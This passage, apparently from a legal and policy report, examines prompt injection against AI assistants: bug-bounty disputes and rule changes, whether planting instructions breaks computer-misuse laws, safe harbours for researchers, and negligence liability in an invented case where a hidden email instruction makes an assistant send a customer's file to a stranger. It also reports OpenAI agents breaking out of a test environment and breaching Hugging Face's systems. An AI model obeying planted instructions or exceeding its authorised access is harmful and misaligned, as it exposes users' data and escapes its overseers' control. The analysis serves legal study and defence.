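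Uzonyi's account is inconsistent about the result of that check. Its summary says OpenAI confirmed that the data belonged to another user, but a later passage says OpenAI confirmed neither this nor that the output contained personal or health information. The later version fits better with the rest of the account, where OpenAI acknowledges only that the output "appeared to contain" sensitive information. The payment and the fix show that OpenAI considered the flaw real, but not that a patient's records leaked.

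The case was probably not a prompt injection either. Uzonyi used the term in the title of his urgent report, but he now says no injected text was involved and attributes the label to the reporting process. Anyone counting injection cases by title would wrongly include it.

Uzonyi mainly recommends that a programme check its internal records before closing a report that appears to contain someone else's data. This is sensible, because wrongly dismissing a real leak can do serious harm, but it would require staff with access to sensitive records to investigate reports that may be entirely invented. The problem is smaller for researchers who test injections on their own accounts, because they can put a made-up document in the test mailbox and see whether that exact document comes out. Uzonyi had no way of knowing what the supposed patient's file contained.

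The $2,000 reward is also open to dispute. It looks small for a P1 finding, though OpenAI may have reduced it because the flaw appeared only under narrow conditions. Payments for the attacks on three GitHub coding agents differed widely, even though the findings were closely related.

A researcher who disagrees with a decision usually has to appeal to the company that made it. Researchers can ask Apple to reassess a reward decision within three weeks, but Apple generally won't consider information added after the fix. Such a rule would disadvantage someone reporting an injection, because the most useful new evidence might be further test runs, which are impossible once the vendor has changed the product.

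Uzonyi also had to wait before publishing. In July 2026 he wrote that OpenAI had allowed him to say only that he had submitted a report and received an award, because its analysis was still in progress. Bugcrowd has since marked the report as disclosed.

### AI-written reports

A programme can investigate doubtful reports only if it doesn't get too many. The number of reports Bugcrowd received more than quadrupled over three weeks in March 2026, and most proved false, according to the Financial Times' *‘Never-ending’ AI slop strains corporate hacking reward schemes*. People can now ask a language model to look for flaws and write a professional report, then submit it without checking whether the flaws exist.

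The same tools also find real vulnerabilities. 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings* notes that Apple has credited researchers who used AI from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. One team said in May that it had used Anthropic's Mythos Preview to build a working attack on Apple's M5 chip in five days. Vendors that banned AI-assisted research would therefore lose good reports, and the companies below have tried other measures.

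#### GitHub's two tiers

GitHub (2026) responded by separating proven researchers from everyone else. Since 27 July it has had these fixed prices for new public reports, and higher ones for an invitation-only group:

| Severity | Public programme | Invitation-only programme |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

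The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) reports that public payments fell by at least half at every level. A critical finding had previously earned between $20,000 and more than $30,000. A researcher can qualify for GitHub's VIP tier with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low ones.

GitHub also limits submissions from people without a good record on HackerOne, the platform it uses. Newcomers can submit up to four initial reports, which is enough for someone with one solid finding. The limit is riskier when a finding is hard to reproduce, because staff may wrongly dismiss a real injection that fails when they try it.

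#### Apple's cap

In June, Apple limited how many new reports a researcher can have open at once and introduced a 30-day cooling-off period. Researchers can ask for a higher limit. Apple's guidelines also rule out rewards for issues that AI discovered "without proper validation". The company may stop processing a researcher's reports for 180 days after repeated ineligible submissions.

The limit can also block useful researchers. Bynario, a seven-person security company, told the Financial Times that Apple had blocked its submissions after it reported five bugs in 2026. It had reported eight the year before, and Apple patched one of them. After the newspaper took up the story, Apple contacted the company and began reviewing its findings, which include a possible way to take full control of a Mac.

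#### Google's freeze

On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source software bounty. It attributed the decision to a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority" of which were invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. Meanwhile, it directs researchers to its other reward programmes and still accepts some reports through its cloud bounty.

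#### OpenAI's higher rewards

OpenAI, by contrast, raised the rewards in its security programme in November. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses. The base maximum for exceptional findings is still $100,000, but bonuses can bring the total to $172,000.

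Part of the bonus depends on the quality of the report, including a reliable demonstration that helps engineers isolate the flaw. This could discourage careless submissions without limiting how many reports a person may send, though larger prizes might also attract more careless submissions. OpenAI agreed to pay the difference on bounties it had awarded in the previous 30 days. Uzonyi had received his $2,000 by July, so it falls outside that period.

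#### What the changes mean for prompt injection

None of the four companies presented its changes as a response to prompt injection, and the effects on it are mostly indirect:

- GitHub's new prices and limits would apply to an injection in Copilot if GitHub accepted it as a vulnerability. The $500 it paid for the attack on its Copilot agent falls between the new public prices for low and medium findings.
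- Apple's cap counts a researcher's open reports whatever they are about, so a report of an injection would use up one of the places.
- Google's freeze covers its open-source software, and its separate AI programme continues. The freeze might affect an injection flaw in an open-source tool such as Gemini CLI, unless Google accepts the report through another programme.
- OpenAI's increase applies to the security programme. Pogorelec reports no change to the Safety Bug Bounty, which is the one that explicitly covers third-party injection.

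OpenAI's increase could nevertheless affect which injections researchers look for. An attack that depends only on fooling the model would still fall under the smaller programme, while one that also uncovers a serious conventional flaw might qualify for the larger rewards. Researchers therefore have good reason to look for flaws that vendors can fix, but less reason to report attacks that only make an agent misuse the tools it is supposed to have.

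## Legal permission to test AI assistants

A bounty programme's rules affect more than payment, because a vendor's permission can make the difference between research and a computer crime. Three terms recur in arguments about that permission:

- Authorisation is permission to use a computer, or to reach particular data on it, from someone entitled to give it.
- Good-faith research is testing that aims to find or correct a security flaw, avoids harming anyone, and serves mainly to make people safer.
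- A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who keep to stated rules.

A researcher who tests an AI assistant without permission runs three risks. A prosecutor may bring criminal charges under a computer-misuse law. The vendor may sue for breach of its terms of service, and in the US it may also be able to sue under the computer-misuse law. The vendor may also close the researcher's account without going to court. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* (Longpre et al.) says many companies have done this.

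### Whether planting text counts as access

The main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Its central offence is obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding authorised access. Courts apply it to practically any computer connected to the internet.

Appeals courts used to disagree about whether breaking a website's terms was enough to violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) described the law as confusing for people who attack machine-learning systems to study them. The Supreme Court cleared up part of the confusion in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a case about a police officer who searched a police database to sell what he found. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was allowed to use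 the database and his motive didn't matter. The test is whether a person is allowed to access a particular area of the system.

*Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, by Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, applies this test to prompt injection. Someone who breaks into a model they have no permission to use at all is almost certainly liable, even with good intentions. A subscriber who talks a chatbot into revealing hidden information is a harder case, because nobody has settled what the "areas" of a language model are. Some passages in *Van Buren* suggest that a person must enter a forbidden area. On that reading, the subscriber might not be liable, because they got the chatbot to reveal the information without entering the area that holds it. Other passages suggest that obtaining off-limits information is enough, however the person gets it.

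With indirect injection, the attacker may never use the assistant. In the mailbox example, the stranger only sends an email, and the employee's assistant opens the confidential document with the employee's permission. Khanna concludes in *Ignore Prior Instructions* that the attack can succeed without anyone technically exceeding their access, since only the assistant goes through any access controls, and it does so legitimately. Albert and colleagues add that intent is also a problem, because the person who arguably accesses the document is the employee, who doesn't know what is happening.

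Ido Kilovaty, by contrast, argues in Lawfare that manipulating AI through prompt injection can be a cybercrime, though he accepts that some of it may be protected speech or security research. The comparison with SQL injection supports him. The legal scholar Orin Kerr considers SQL injection unauthorised, even though the attacker types into a public form and the website's own software fetches the records. If that counts as unauthorised access, prompt injection could too, even when the victim's own software lets the attacker in.

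A prosecutor could also argue that the employee and the assistant are merely the attacker's tools. Albert and colleagues consider this argument for attackers who poison a model's training data, and call it a novel theory that a court might not accept. The argument seems stronger for a stolen mailbox. Criminal law generally treats someone who uses an unwitting helper as the offender, and a sentence asking for confidential documents is good evidence of what its writer wanted. A court would probably look for a way to convict the thief, but the defence has a real argument from the statute's wording.

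A researcher who plants text in their own mailbox is in a much better legal position because the owner of the data has agreed to the test. That agreement may not be enough if the assistant visits another company's site. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) describes Amazon's case against Perplexity, whose Comet browser could shop from inside customers' Amazon accounts at their request, although Amazon's terms limited agents to the public parts of its site. On 9 March a federal judge found that Amazon was likely to win under the CFAA and ordered a preliminary injunction. The ruling is not a final judgment, but it suggests that anyone who tests a browsing agent on a live shop or bank site may face similar claims.

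### What a malicious attacker could be charged with

The likely offence depends on what the injection did. Stealing the contents of a mailbox falls under the access offence, with the difficulties described above. The CFAA also has a fraud offence, but it too requires unauthorised access. A phishing attack like the one on Bunq's assistant would be easier to prosecute as ordinary fraud, which depends more on the deception and the money than on how the attacker gained access to a computer.

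A separate CFAA offence covers anyone who knowingly causes the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. The offence doesn't require the person to access the computer. Damage means harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems, and Albert and colleagues report that courts generally don't count a leak alone. The offence therefore fits an injection that deletes files, or one that halves the figures in a financial report, as Håkon Måløy's did, better than it fits a data leak such as EchoLeak.

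Prosecutors would still have to show that an English sentence is a "command". One court has defined the term broadly, as something that can be sent to a computer to make it do something. In 2008, however, when Boston's transit authority tried to stop students from giving a talk about riding the subway for free, the judge leaned towards a more technical meaning. That case settled without a written opinion. A defendant might also argue that punishing plain English violates the First Amendment. If the text was on a web page, the defence could say that the attacker transmitted nothing, because the victim's assistant fetched it. Prosecutors would avoid most of this problem if the attacker had emailed the injection.

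Khanna proposes changing the CFAA so that "exceeds authorized access" includes making an authorised system act outside its user's objectives. This would close the legal gap for stolen mailboxes, but it could apply to too many people. Many website owners plant text to make scrapers produce nonsense, and they too are making a system act outside its user's objectives. An amendment would need a further condition, such as intent to take private data, and an exception for research.

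### The Justice Department's promise to researchers

Under the Department of Justice's charging policy, *9-48.000*, last updated in May 2022, federal prosecutors should decline a CFAA case if the evidence shows that the defendant was doing, and meant to do, good-faith security research. Looking for flaws in order to extort the system's owner doesn't count as good-faith research.

The policy also bars prosecutors from charging a person with exceeding authorised access merely for breaking a public website's terms of service. For that charge, the system must be divided into areas "through computer code or configuration", and the defendant must have known the facts that put an area off limits. Another user's mailbox is clearly such an area. It's much less clear that a system prompt is one if its only protection is an English instruction telling the model to keep it secret. But the department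 notes that a barrier need not work to count as evidence, so a filter the researcher got past could help show that they knew the area was off limits.

The policy may not cover all AI testing. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, told CyberScoop that it "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*). The policy's definition refers to a "security flaw or vulnerability", so the dispute over what to call prompt injection has legal consequences. An indirect injection that leaks email should qualify, while a jailbreak that only produces rude text might not. A vendor's decision to close a report as expected behaviour shouldn't by itself rule out coverage, because the definition covers testing for a flaw, whether or not one is found.

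A defendant cannot enforce the policy in court, and the department could withdraw it. The policy also applies only to federal prosecutors. A state prosecutor could still bring charges under state law, and a company could still sue, as Amazon did.

### The UK's Computer Misuse Act

Section 1 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. This fits indirect injection better than the American wording does, because the attacker only has to cause a computer to do something. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts meant to impair a computer or the reliability of its data, so it would fit the falsified report.

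The same broad wording also covers researchers, and the Act has no defence for good-faith testing. Researchers have to rely on prosecutors deciding that a case would not be in the public interest. According to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, a senior police officer assured one researcher, who worried about having accessed a criminal's network, that prosecution would not be in the public interest. An insurer is unlikely to accept that kind of assurance.

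The government has promised to change this. In December 2025, the security minister Dan Jarvis said it was looking at a "statutory defence" for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities (Computer Weekly). The King's Speech in May 2026 included a reform of the Act, and in July the CyberUp Campaign still expected the reform to be part of a forthcoming National Security Bill (*Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform*).

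People briefed on the plans told The Record that the defence would be very narrow:

- it would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems;
- researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability;
- they would have to be British nationals with an accreditation that only about 300 people hold;
- they would have to carry out the tests themselves.

These details come from unnamed sources, and the Home Office said it was still refining the proposal. If they are right, the reform would do almost nothing for researchers testing prompt injection, because planting an email and waiting for an assistant to read it isn't scanning. A researcher who had to stop at the first success also couldn't measure how often the attack works. The plans reportedly don't address AI tools, so it is unclear whether a test run by an automated attacker would count as the researcher's own.

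### What a vendor can promise

GitHub publishes a fairly typical safe harbour. It considers research that follows its bounty policy to be "authorized" under the CFAA, waives conflicting site rules, and promises not to sue or call the police over accidental or good-faith violations. This deals with the largest part of the problem, because access that the owner has authorised is hard to prosecute as unauthorised. The promise has limits, though:

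| Risk | What the vendor can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal charge | Authorise the test and decline to complain | Stop a prosecutor from bringing a case |
| Civil claim | Give up its own claims | Give up the claims of other companies or people |
| Loss of account | Waive the rules that the test breaks | Protect the researcher's accounts with other companies |

GitHub states that it can't bind third parties and won't pay for a researcher's defence against them. If a third party takes action, GitHub will make it known that the researcher complied with its policy. It also won't share the researcher's name without written permission.

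These limits matter more for AI assistants than for most products because an assistant's usefulness often depends on connecting to other companies' services. When Check Point's demonstration made ChatGPT fetch email from a connected Gmail account, a promise from OpenAI could cover ChatGPT but not Gmail. Automated testing adds to the risk. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) discuss an incident in July in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without direct human instruction. They ask whether a company can be liable under the CFAA when an autonomous agent does the hacking. A researcher whose testing agent went beyond its intended targets would face the same question with less legal help than a company has.

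A safe harbour's exclusions may also cover prompt injection. IBM (2025) excludes social engineering from its safe harbour, along with tests that compromise or exfiltrate data. OpenAI has compared prompt injection to social engineering, and a company with the same view could decide that an exclusion like IBM's applies. Before starting, a researcher should ask the company whether its safe harbour covers the planned tests and get the answer in writing.

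### When a stranger's data appears

Suppose a researcher plants an instruction in their own test mailbox, and the assistant replies with what looks like another customer's medical letter. The researcher didn't intend to obtain the letter, so receiving the first reply is unlikely to be a crime under either country's access offence. If the product were GitHub's, the company's promise would cover an accidental violation.

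Repeating the test is riskier because the researcher now knows that the attack may expose somebody else's data. They would find it harder to argue that they had designed the test to avoid harm, and the Justice Department cites accessing another person's account as an example of what it may still charge. Yet a bounty programme may push a researcher to repeat the test, as when reviewers asked Uzonyi for proof of impact.

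The safest course is to stop, keep no more of the data than the report needs, and ask the vendor to check its own logs. If the vendor wants another test, it should authorise it in writing, preferably between two test accounts. Even then, the vendor's safe harbour doesn't bind the patient, who never agreed to it and may have rights against the vendor or the researcher.

### Terms written for AI research

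Researchers began to ask for AI-specific protection in March 2024, when 23 experts published a paper calling for legal and technical safe harbours. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support. A policy brief from Stanford University's HAI institute argues that leading companies' terms prohibit independent safety research and in effect threaten researchers with bans or lawsuits. The experts asked for both legal and technical protection because legal protection alone would not stop companies from banning researchers.

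People in the bug bounty industry joined the call in 2025. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, co-written by the founder of Bugcrowd, urged AI companies to define what researchers may test and to exempt those who follow the rules from liability. Two HackerOne staff also took part. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets note that HackerOne had asked the Justice Department to extend its good-faith policy to AI research.

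On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched standard terms called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. A company that adopts them agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support researchers if a third party brings a claim. The terms apply only to AI systems that the company owns or controls.

The terms are optional, whereas HackerOne's older safe harbour for conventional security research is on by default for new programmes. HackerOne says that adopting either one doesn't change a programme's scope, so a company can display the AI badge while leaving its assistant off the list of products researchers may test.

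HackerOne also says a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, or withdraw protection afterwards. But GitHub, which runs its bounty on HackerOne, reserves "the sole right" to decide whether a violation of its policy was accidental or in good faith. HackerOne's approach is fairer to researchers, because their findings may have just embarrassed the company judging them.

Some vendors' rules also limit testing in a way that suits prompt injection poorly. Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop quotes it, allows only what is "minimally required to reasonably prove" that a vulnerability may exist. One successful attempt is often enough for an ordinary bug, but an injection usually needs many more, especially to show that it meets OpenAI's 50 per cent threshold. A safe harbour for AI research should therefore state that this minimum includes repeated runs on the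 researcher's own test accounts.

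## Liability for negligence and defective products

Suppose an accountancy firm gives its staff an assistant that can read mail, search the firm's files and send messages. An employee asks it to summarise the morning's mail. One message, from a stranger, contains a hidden instruction, and the assistant follows it by sending a customer's file to an outside address. The file includes her tax return, her bank details and a scan of her passport. Two weeks later, somebody uses these details to steal €4,000 from her, and nobody can find the stranger who sent the message.

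The customer could try to claim from the firm (the deployer), the vendor that sold it the assistant, the separate company that provides the model, or the employee. The case is invented, and no published judgment or lawsuit appears to be about harm from prompt injection. According to Mondaq's *Prompt injection social engineering attacks on AI*, it is unclear whether a failure to test for such attacks would fall under negligence, product liability or laws that don't exist yet.

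The lawsuits closest to a prompt injection case concern the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that a public interest law group sued in September, arguing that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". OpenAI calls the suit meritless, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. California's attorney general filed another suit on 16 November. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports that this suit involves about 700 agents and seeks $2,500 for each proven violation. Both suits are about what OpenAI's agents did during its own tests. A ruling could settle whether a company is liable for its agents' actions, but probably not who is liable when a criminal has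 manipulated an agent.

### Blaming the assistant

The firm or the vendor might argue that the assistant acted on its own. That argument failed in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small claims case decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal. The airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that a customer could apply for a bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket, but the airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt had paid $1,630.36 for flights that should have cost $979.48, and the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay the difference, plus interest and fees.

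Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Later accounts often attribute the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, but it comes from the tribunal's paraphrase of the airline's argument.

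*Moffatt* only partly helps the accountancy firm's customer. It is a small claims decision that doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and it was about a customer who relied on a chatbot's false statement. No outsider had manipulated the chatbot. Air Canada also gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the decision offers little guidance on what a careful company should do.

California has since banned the defence. Under AB 316, a statute in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for senators before the vote, states that no defendant was known to have used this argument successfully. Two business groups objected that the bill might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system. The legislature added a clarification,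 and the final text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, still allows defendants to argue about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

Because of that exception, a vendor sued in California over a prompt injection attack could still argue that a criminal caused the harm or that the firm set the assistant up carelessly, though it could not blame the assistant itself.

#### The assistant as the firm's agent

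Some lawyers would start with agency law, the rules on when one person is bound by what another does for them. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, US courts will probably ask whether the company that deployed an AI agent had authorised the agent's actions. Authority can be actual, given through the company's instructions or settings, or apparent, arising when outsiders reasonably believe the agent has it.

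Neither actual nor apparent authority fits the case of the leaked file well. The firm allowed its assistant to send messages, but nobody authorised it to send this one. Apparent authority protects people who rely on what an agent seems entitled to do, and the customer did not rely on any such appearance, because only the thief dealt with the assistant.

Apparent authority is more relevant when somebody injects a prompt to get a bargain. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, describes a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot that users manipulated into offering a car worth about $70,000 for $1. The chatbot told one of them that the offer was legally binding. A buyer who had tricked the chatbot would struggle to show that they reasonably believed it had authority to make such a sale.

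Schneier on Security's *AI and Liability* takes the simpler view that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. A company that would be liable for a human writer's mistakes should be liable for the same mistakes by an AI. This works well for false statements, but for planted instructions the result depends on what the law compares the assistant with. A human clerk might fall for a clever scam without being careless, in which case the employer might not be liable. But no sensible clerk would email a customer's passport to a stranger because of a sentence hidden in white text. If courts held assistants to a clerk's standard, firms would lose nearly all cases involving planted instructions.

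Under English law, an employer can be vicariously liable for an employee's wrongs, meaning liable without being at fault itself. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that this rule doesn't currently apply to an AI tool because the tool is not a person. The customer therefore has to identify a person or company that was careless.

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes using the log of the user's requests and the agent's actions to find where the agent departed from its task. That point is easy to find in the invented case, because the employee asked for a summary and the assistant sent a file. But none of Yao's four example cases involves an instruction planted by an outsider, and knowing when the assistant went wrong doesn't settle who should have prevented it.

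### Negligence

To win a claim for negligence, the customer has to prove four things:

1. the defendant owed her a duty to take care;
2. it breached the duty by doing less than a reasonable person would have done;
3. the breach caused her loss;
4. the loss is of a kind that the law compensates.

Och (2026) points out in *Negligence & AI* that negligence attracts people harmed by AI because it is flexible and familiar. Scholars disagree about whether it can handle these cases. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, criticises the common assumption that AI is too opaque and unpredictable for existing rules. Ramakrishnan, writing in the Yale Journal on Regulation, gives a qualified defence of negligence for the developers of general-purpose models, but he introduces tort law mainly as a way to govern risks of physical injury. The biggest problem for a customer claiming negligence over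 a leaked file is that the leak causes no physical injury.

The most detailed official guidance is on English law. On 7 July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group supported by the Ministry of Justice, published a legal statement on unintended harm caused by AI. The statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, concludes that courts can handle most such cases by extending existing law. It isn't legally binding, as Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) notes, but judges have cited the taskforce's earlier statements on other technologies.

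#### Duty

A duty of care usually depends on how closely the defendant is connected to the victim and how easily it could have foreseen the harm.

| Party | Connection to the customer | Duty of care |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | Works for her and holds her file | Probable, though English courts may leave data security to data protection law |
| Vendor | Sold the assistant to the firm | Arguable |
| Model provider | Supplied a general-purpose model to the vendor | Unlikely on the taskforce's view |
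| Employee | Handles her file for the firm | Possible, but the employee did nothing careless |

Of these parties, the vendor is the one whose duty is hardest to determine. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce thinks that the developer of a narrowly targeted application, such as software that helps radiologists read scans, may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, hard for users to detect and harmful. The vendor of a mail assistant knows about prompt injection, and the firm's staff can't detect hidden text. But a mail assistant has many more uses than a scan reader, and a leaked file is a much less serious harm than a missed tumour.

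The taskforce also suggests that a developer is more likely to have taken on a duty if it has already released updates to reduce risks. This seems to penalize vendors for reducing risks, but A&O Shearman replies that a vendor that stopped releasing updates would be more likely to cause harm, and more likely to be in breach if a court found a duty anyway. Vendors of hosted assistants can't easily avoid the issue, because they update their products all the time.

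For model providers, the taskforce relies on foreseeability. People can use a general-purpose model for almost anything, so its provider may be unable to foresee a particular harm. This argument is persuasive for unusual uses, but reading email is a common one. Providers advertise their models for use in agents and publish how often planted instructions succeed against them. A provider that has measured this risk cannot credibly call it unforeseeable, though it may still owe no duty to a person it has no dealings with.

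The employee is probably not liable, because the firm wanted the assistant to be asked to summarise mail and the planted text was hidden. If the employee had been careless, for instance by switching off an approval step, the firm could be vicariously liable. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, makes the same point about an employee's wrongful use of AI.

#### Breach

The taskforce's examples of careless professionals suggest asking whether the firm investigated the assistant before buying it, understood the assistant's limits, told customers that it was using AI, and had a person check what the assistant did. A&O Shearman reports that putting a client's confidential information into an AI system that doesn't sufficiently protect it is likely to be negligent.

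The word "sufficiently" is hard to apply when every model can be fooled. A court can ask whether the firm should have connected an assistant with this weakness to customers' files and let it send email without approval, but it can't reasonably demand an assistant that never follows planted instructions, because no such product is available.

A well-known American test, from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. If B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss, it is careless to omit the precaution when:

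B < P × L

Suppose the firm's assistant sends 4,000 messages a year to new outside addresses, and an employee needs 15 seconds to approve each one. Approval would take about 17 hours a year, which costs €500 at €30 an hour. If a leak would cost the firm's customers €50,000 in total, and approval would always prevent it, the precaution is worth its cost when the chance of a leak is above 1 per cent a year. Omitting it would therefore be careless if the chance were 3 per cent, but not if it were 0.3 per cent.

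Nobody knows the value of P, because confirmed losses are rare and vendors' test results don't show how likely an attack on this firm is. Courts seldom do the calculation explicitly, and English judges weigh the same factors without a formula. The example still shows why a cheap control over outgoing mail is easier to demand than a redesign that stops the assistant doing most of its work.

The same reasoning applies to the vendor. Frankfurt Kurnit expects claimants to argue that an agent lacked adequate safeguards, didn't require human approval for risky actions or hadn't been tested against foreseeable misuse. The customer's best argument is probably that the vendor could have held any message that carried a customer's file to a new address until somebody approved it. This is much stronger than the general claim that the vendor should have built a model that can't be fooled.

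Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* quotes two law professors on how hard breach is to prove. Ryan Calo warns that norms for reasonable AI safety are still emerging, which makes it harder to show that a company fell below them. Anat Lior replies in part that courts don't always need to understand a model's internals. If a self-driving car runs a red light, that may be enough to infer fault. An assistant that emails a passport to a stranger is only partly comparable. Engineers know how to stop most cars from running red lights, but prompt injection can cause a leak even when the vendor took every sensible precaution.

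#### What follows from calling the problem unsolved

Vendors have publicly stated that prompt injection may never be fully solved. In court, each side could use this.

The customer would use the vendor's public statement that its product can be hijacked to prove foreseeability, since the vendor could not then claim to be surprised by a hijacking. Yao discusses Lior's argument that courts can find a failure foreseeable if that class of failure was foreseeable, even if nobody could have predicted the exact text of the injection. Yao accepts that this argument helps to establish a duty, but not that it shows how to divide the blame between several parties.

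The vendor would answer that it wasn't careless to leave a problem unsolved when nobody can solve it. This is a fair reply to the claim that its model should have resisted the attack, but a poor one to the claim that the vendor shouldn't have let a model it knew to be unreliable send files without a check. The more firmly the vendor insists that no model can be trusted with planted text, the harder it is to justify a design that relies on the model alone.

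The vendor could also present the same statement as a warning, but how much this helps depends on who read it and whether they could act on it. A firm can do little with a sentence in a blog post about unsolved problems. If the warning was "Don't let the assistant send messages without approval while it can read outside mail", the firm would know how to avoid the harm and would bear much more of the blame for ignoring it. Neither warning helps the vendor against a claim by the customer, who never saw it and didn't choose the assistant.

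Courts may also give little weight to general disclaimers. According to Schneier on Security, a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users know not to trust AI blindly. That case was about false statements, which a reader could have checked, whereas the customer in the invented case had no opportunity to check anything.

#### Causation and the missing attacker

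The customer must first show that she would not have suffered the loss if the defendant had not been careless. This is fairly easy to show if the missing precaution was an approval step, because an employee who saw that a passport was about to be sent to a stranger would probably have stopped it. It is harder if she argues that the vendor should have used a more resistant model, because that model might also have followed the instruction.

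Published success rates can help here. Let p be the share of attacks that succeed against the assistant as sold, and q the share that would succeed with the missing precaution. At most a share q of all attacks can succeed in both conditions. So among the attacks that beat the assistant as sold, no more than q/p would also have beaten the precaution. The chance that it would have stopped the attack is therefore at least:

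1 − q/p

Civil courts usually require proof that something is more likely than not. A precaution that more than halves the success rate of attacks meets this standard for showing that it would have stopped a particular attack, if the rates fit that kind of attack. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, detecting and removing suspected injections cut successful attacks from 17.0 to 6.6 per cent, so it would have stopped at least 61 per cent of the attacks that had succeeded. Repeating the user's request cut them only to 10.4 per cent, so it would have stopped at least 39 per cent, which is not enough to meet the standard. A court might reasonably hesitate to decide a case on averages from other tests, and would prefer that an expert run the email in question against the assistant involved, with and without the precaution.

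That requires somebody to have kept the email, the logs and the version of the model. A&O Shearman reports the taskforce's view that English courts can draw inferences in the claimant's favour when a defendant's failure to keep records caused the uncertainty. The taskforce also mentions using simulations with different inputs or safeguards to prove causation. Both would suit prompt injection cases, because a vendor can replace a hosted model long before trial.

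A criminal's involvement can also defeat a negligence claim, because courts sometimes hold that a third party's deliberate act breaks the chain of causation between the earlier carelessness and the harm. According to Slaughter and May, the taskforce doubts that developers or deployers would usually be liable when a criminal misuses their AI. It allows exceptions where the AI was plainly dangerous or the defendant ought to have stopped the misuse.

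The second exception could easily cover prompt injection. In the 1948 English case *Stansbie v Troman*, a decorator left a house unlocked while he went out to buy wallpaper, and a thief stole jewellery. The decorator was liable because theft was what he should have guarded against. US law has a similar rule: a crime doesn't excuse a defendant if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. The main reason to limit what an assistant can do after reading a stranger's email is that the stranger may be a criminal. If the firm or the vendor had a duty to take that precaution, it would be odd to excuse them because a criminal sent the email.

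The taskforce compares the developer of a general-purpose AI system to a knife manufacturer, who knows that some buyers will use the knives for violence. It thinks a developer might be responsible for creating a "source of danger" by releasing a system without suitable safeguards, but that such cases would be rare. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because AI misuse could do far more damage. The comparison also fits prompt injection poorly, because the attacker can turn a firm's own assistant against the firm's customer, whereas a knife is misused by the person holding it. A defective lock that strangers can easily open is a closer comparison, and the burglar's crime would not excuse the lock's manufacturer.

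The customer also has to show that the leak led to the theft of the €4,000, because the thief might have got her bank details from another breach. If the stranger can't be found, she will have to rely on the timing and on details that appeared only in this file.

#### Loss

Even if the customer proves all this, she may not recover damages for negligence. English and American courts readily award damages for injury and damaged property, but are much more reluctant when the victim has only lost money or suffered distress.

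In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), hackers had stolen customers' data from a British retailer. The High Court struck out a customer's negligence claim because data protection law already governed the retailer's duties, and because distress without a recognised psychiatric illness isn't damage in negligence. The customer's claims for misuse of private information and breach of confidence failed because the hackers, not the retailer, had taken the data. Somebody suing the accountancy firm might argue that this reasoning doesn't apply, because the firm's own assistant sent the file. A court would have to decide whether sending the file was still the firm's act if a criminal had induced it.

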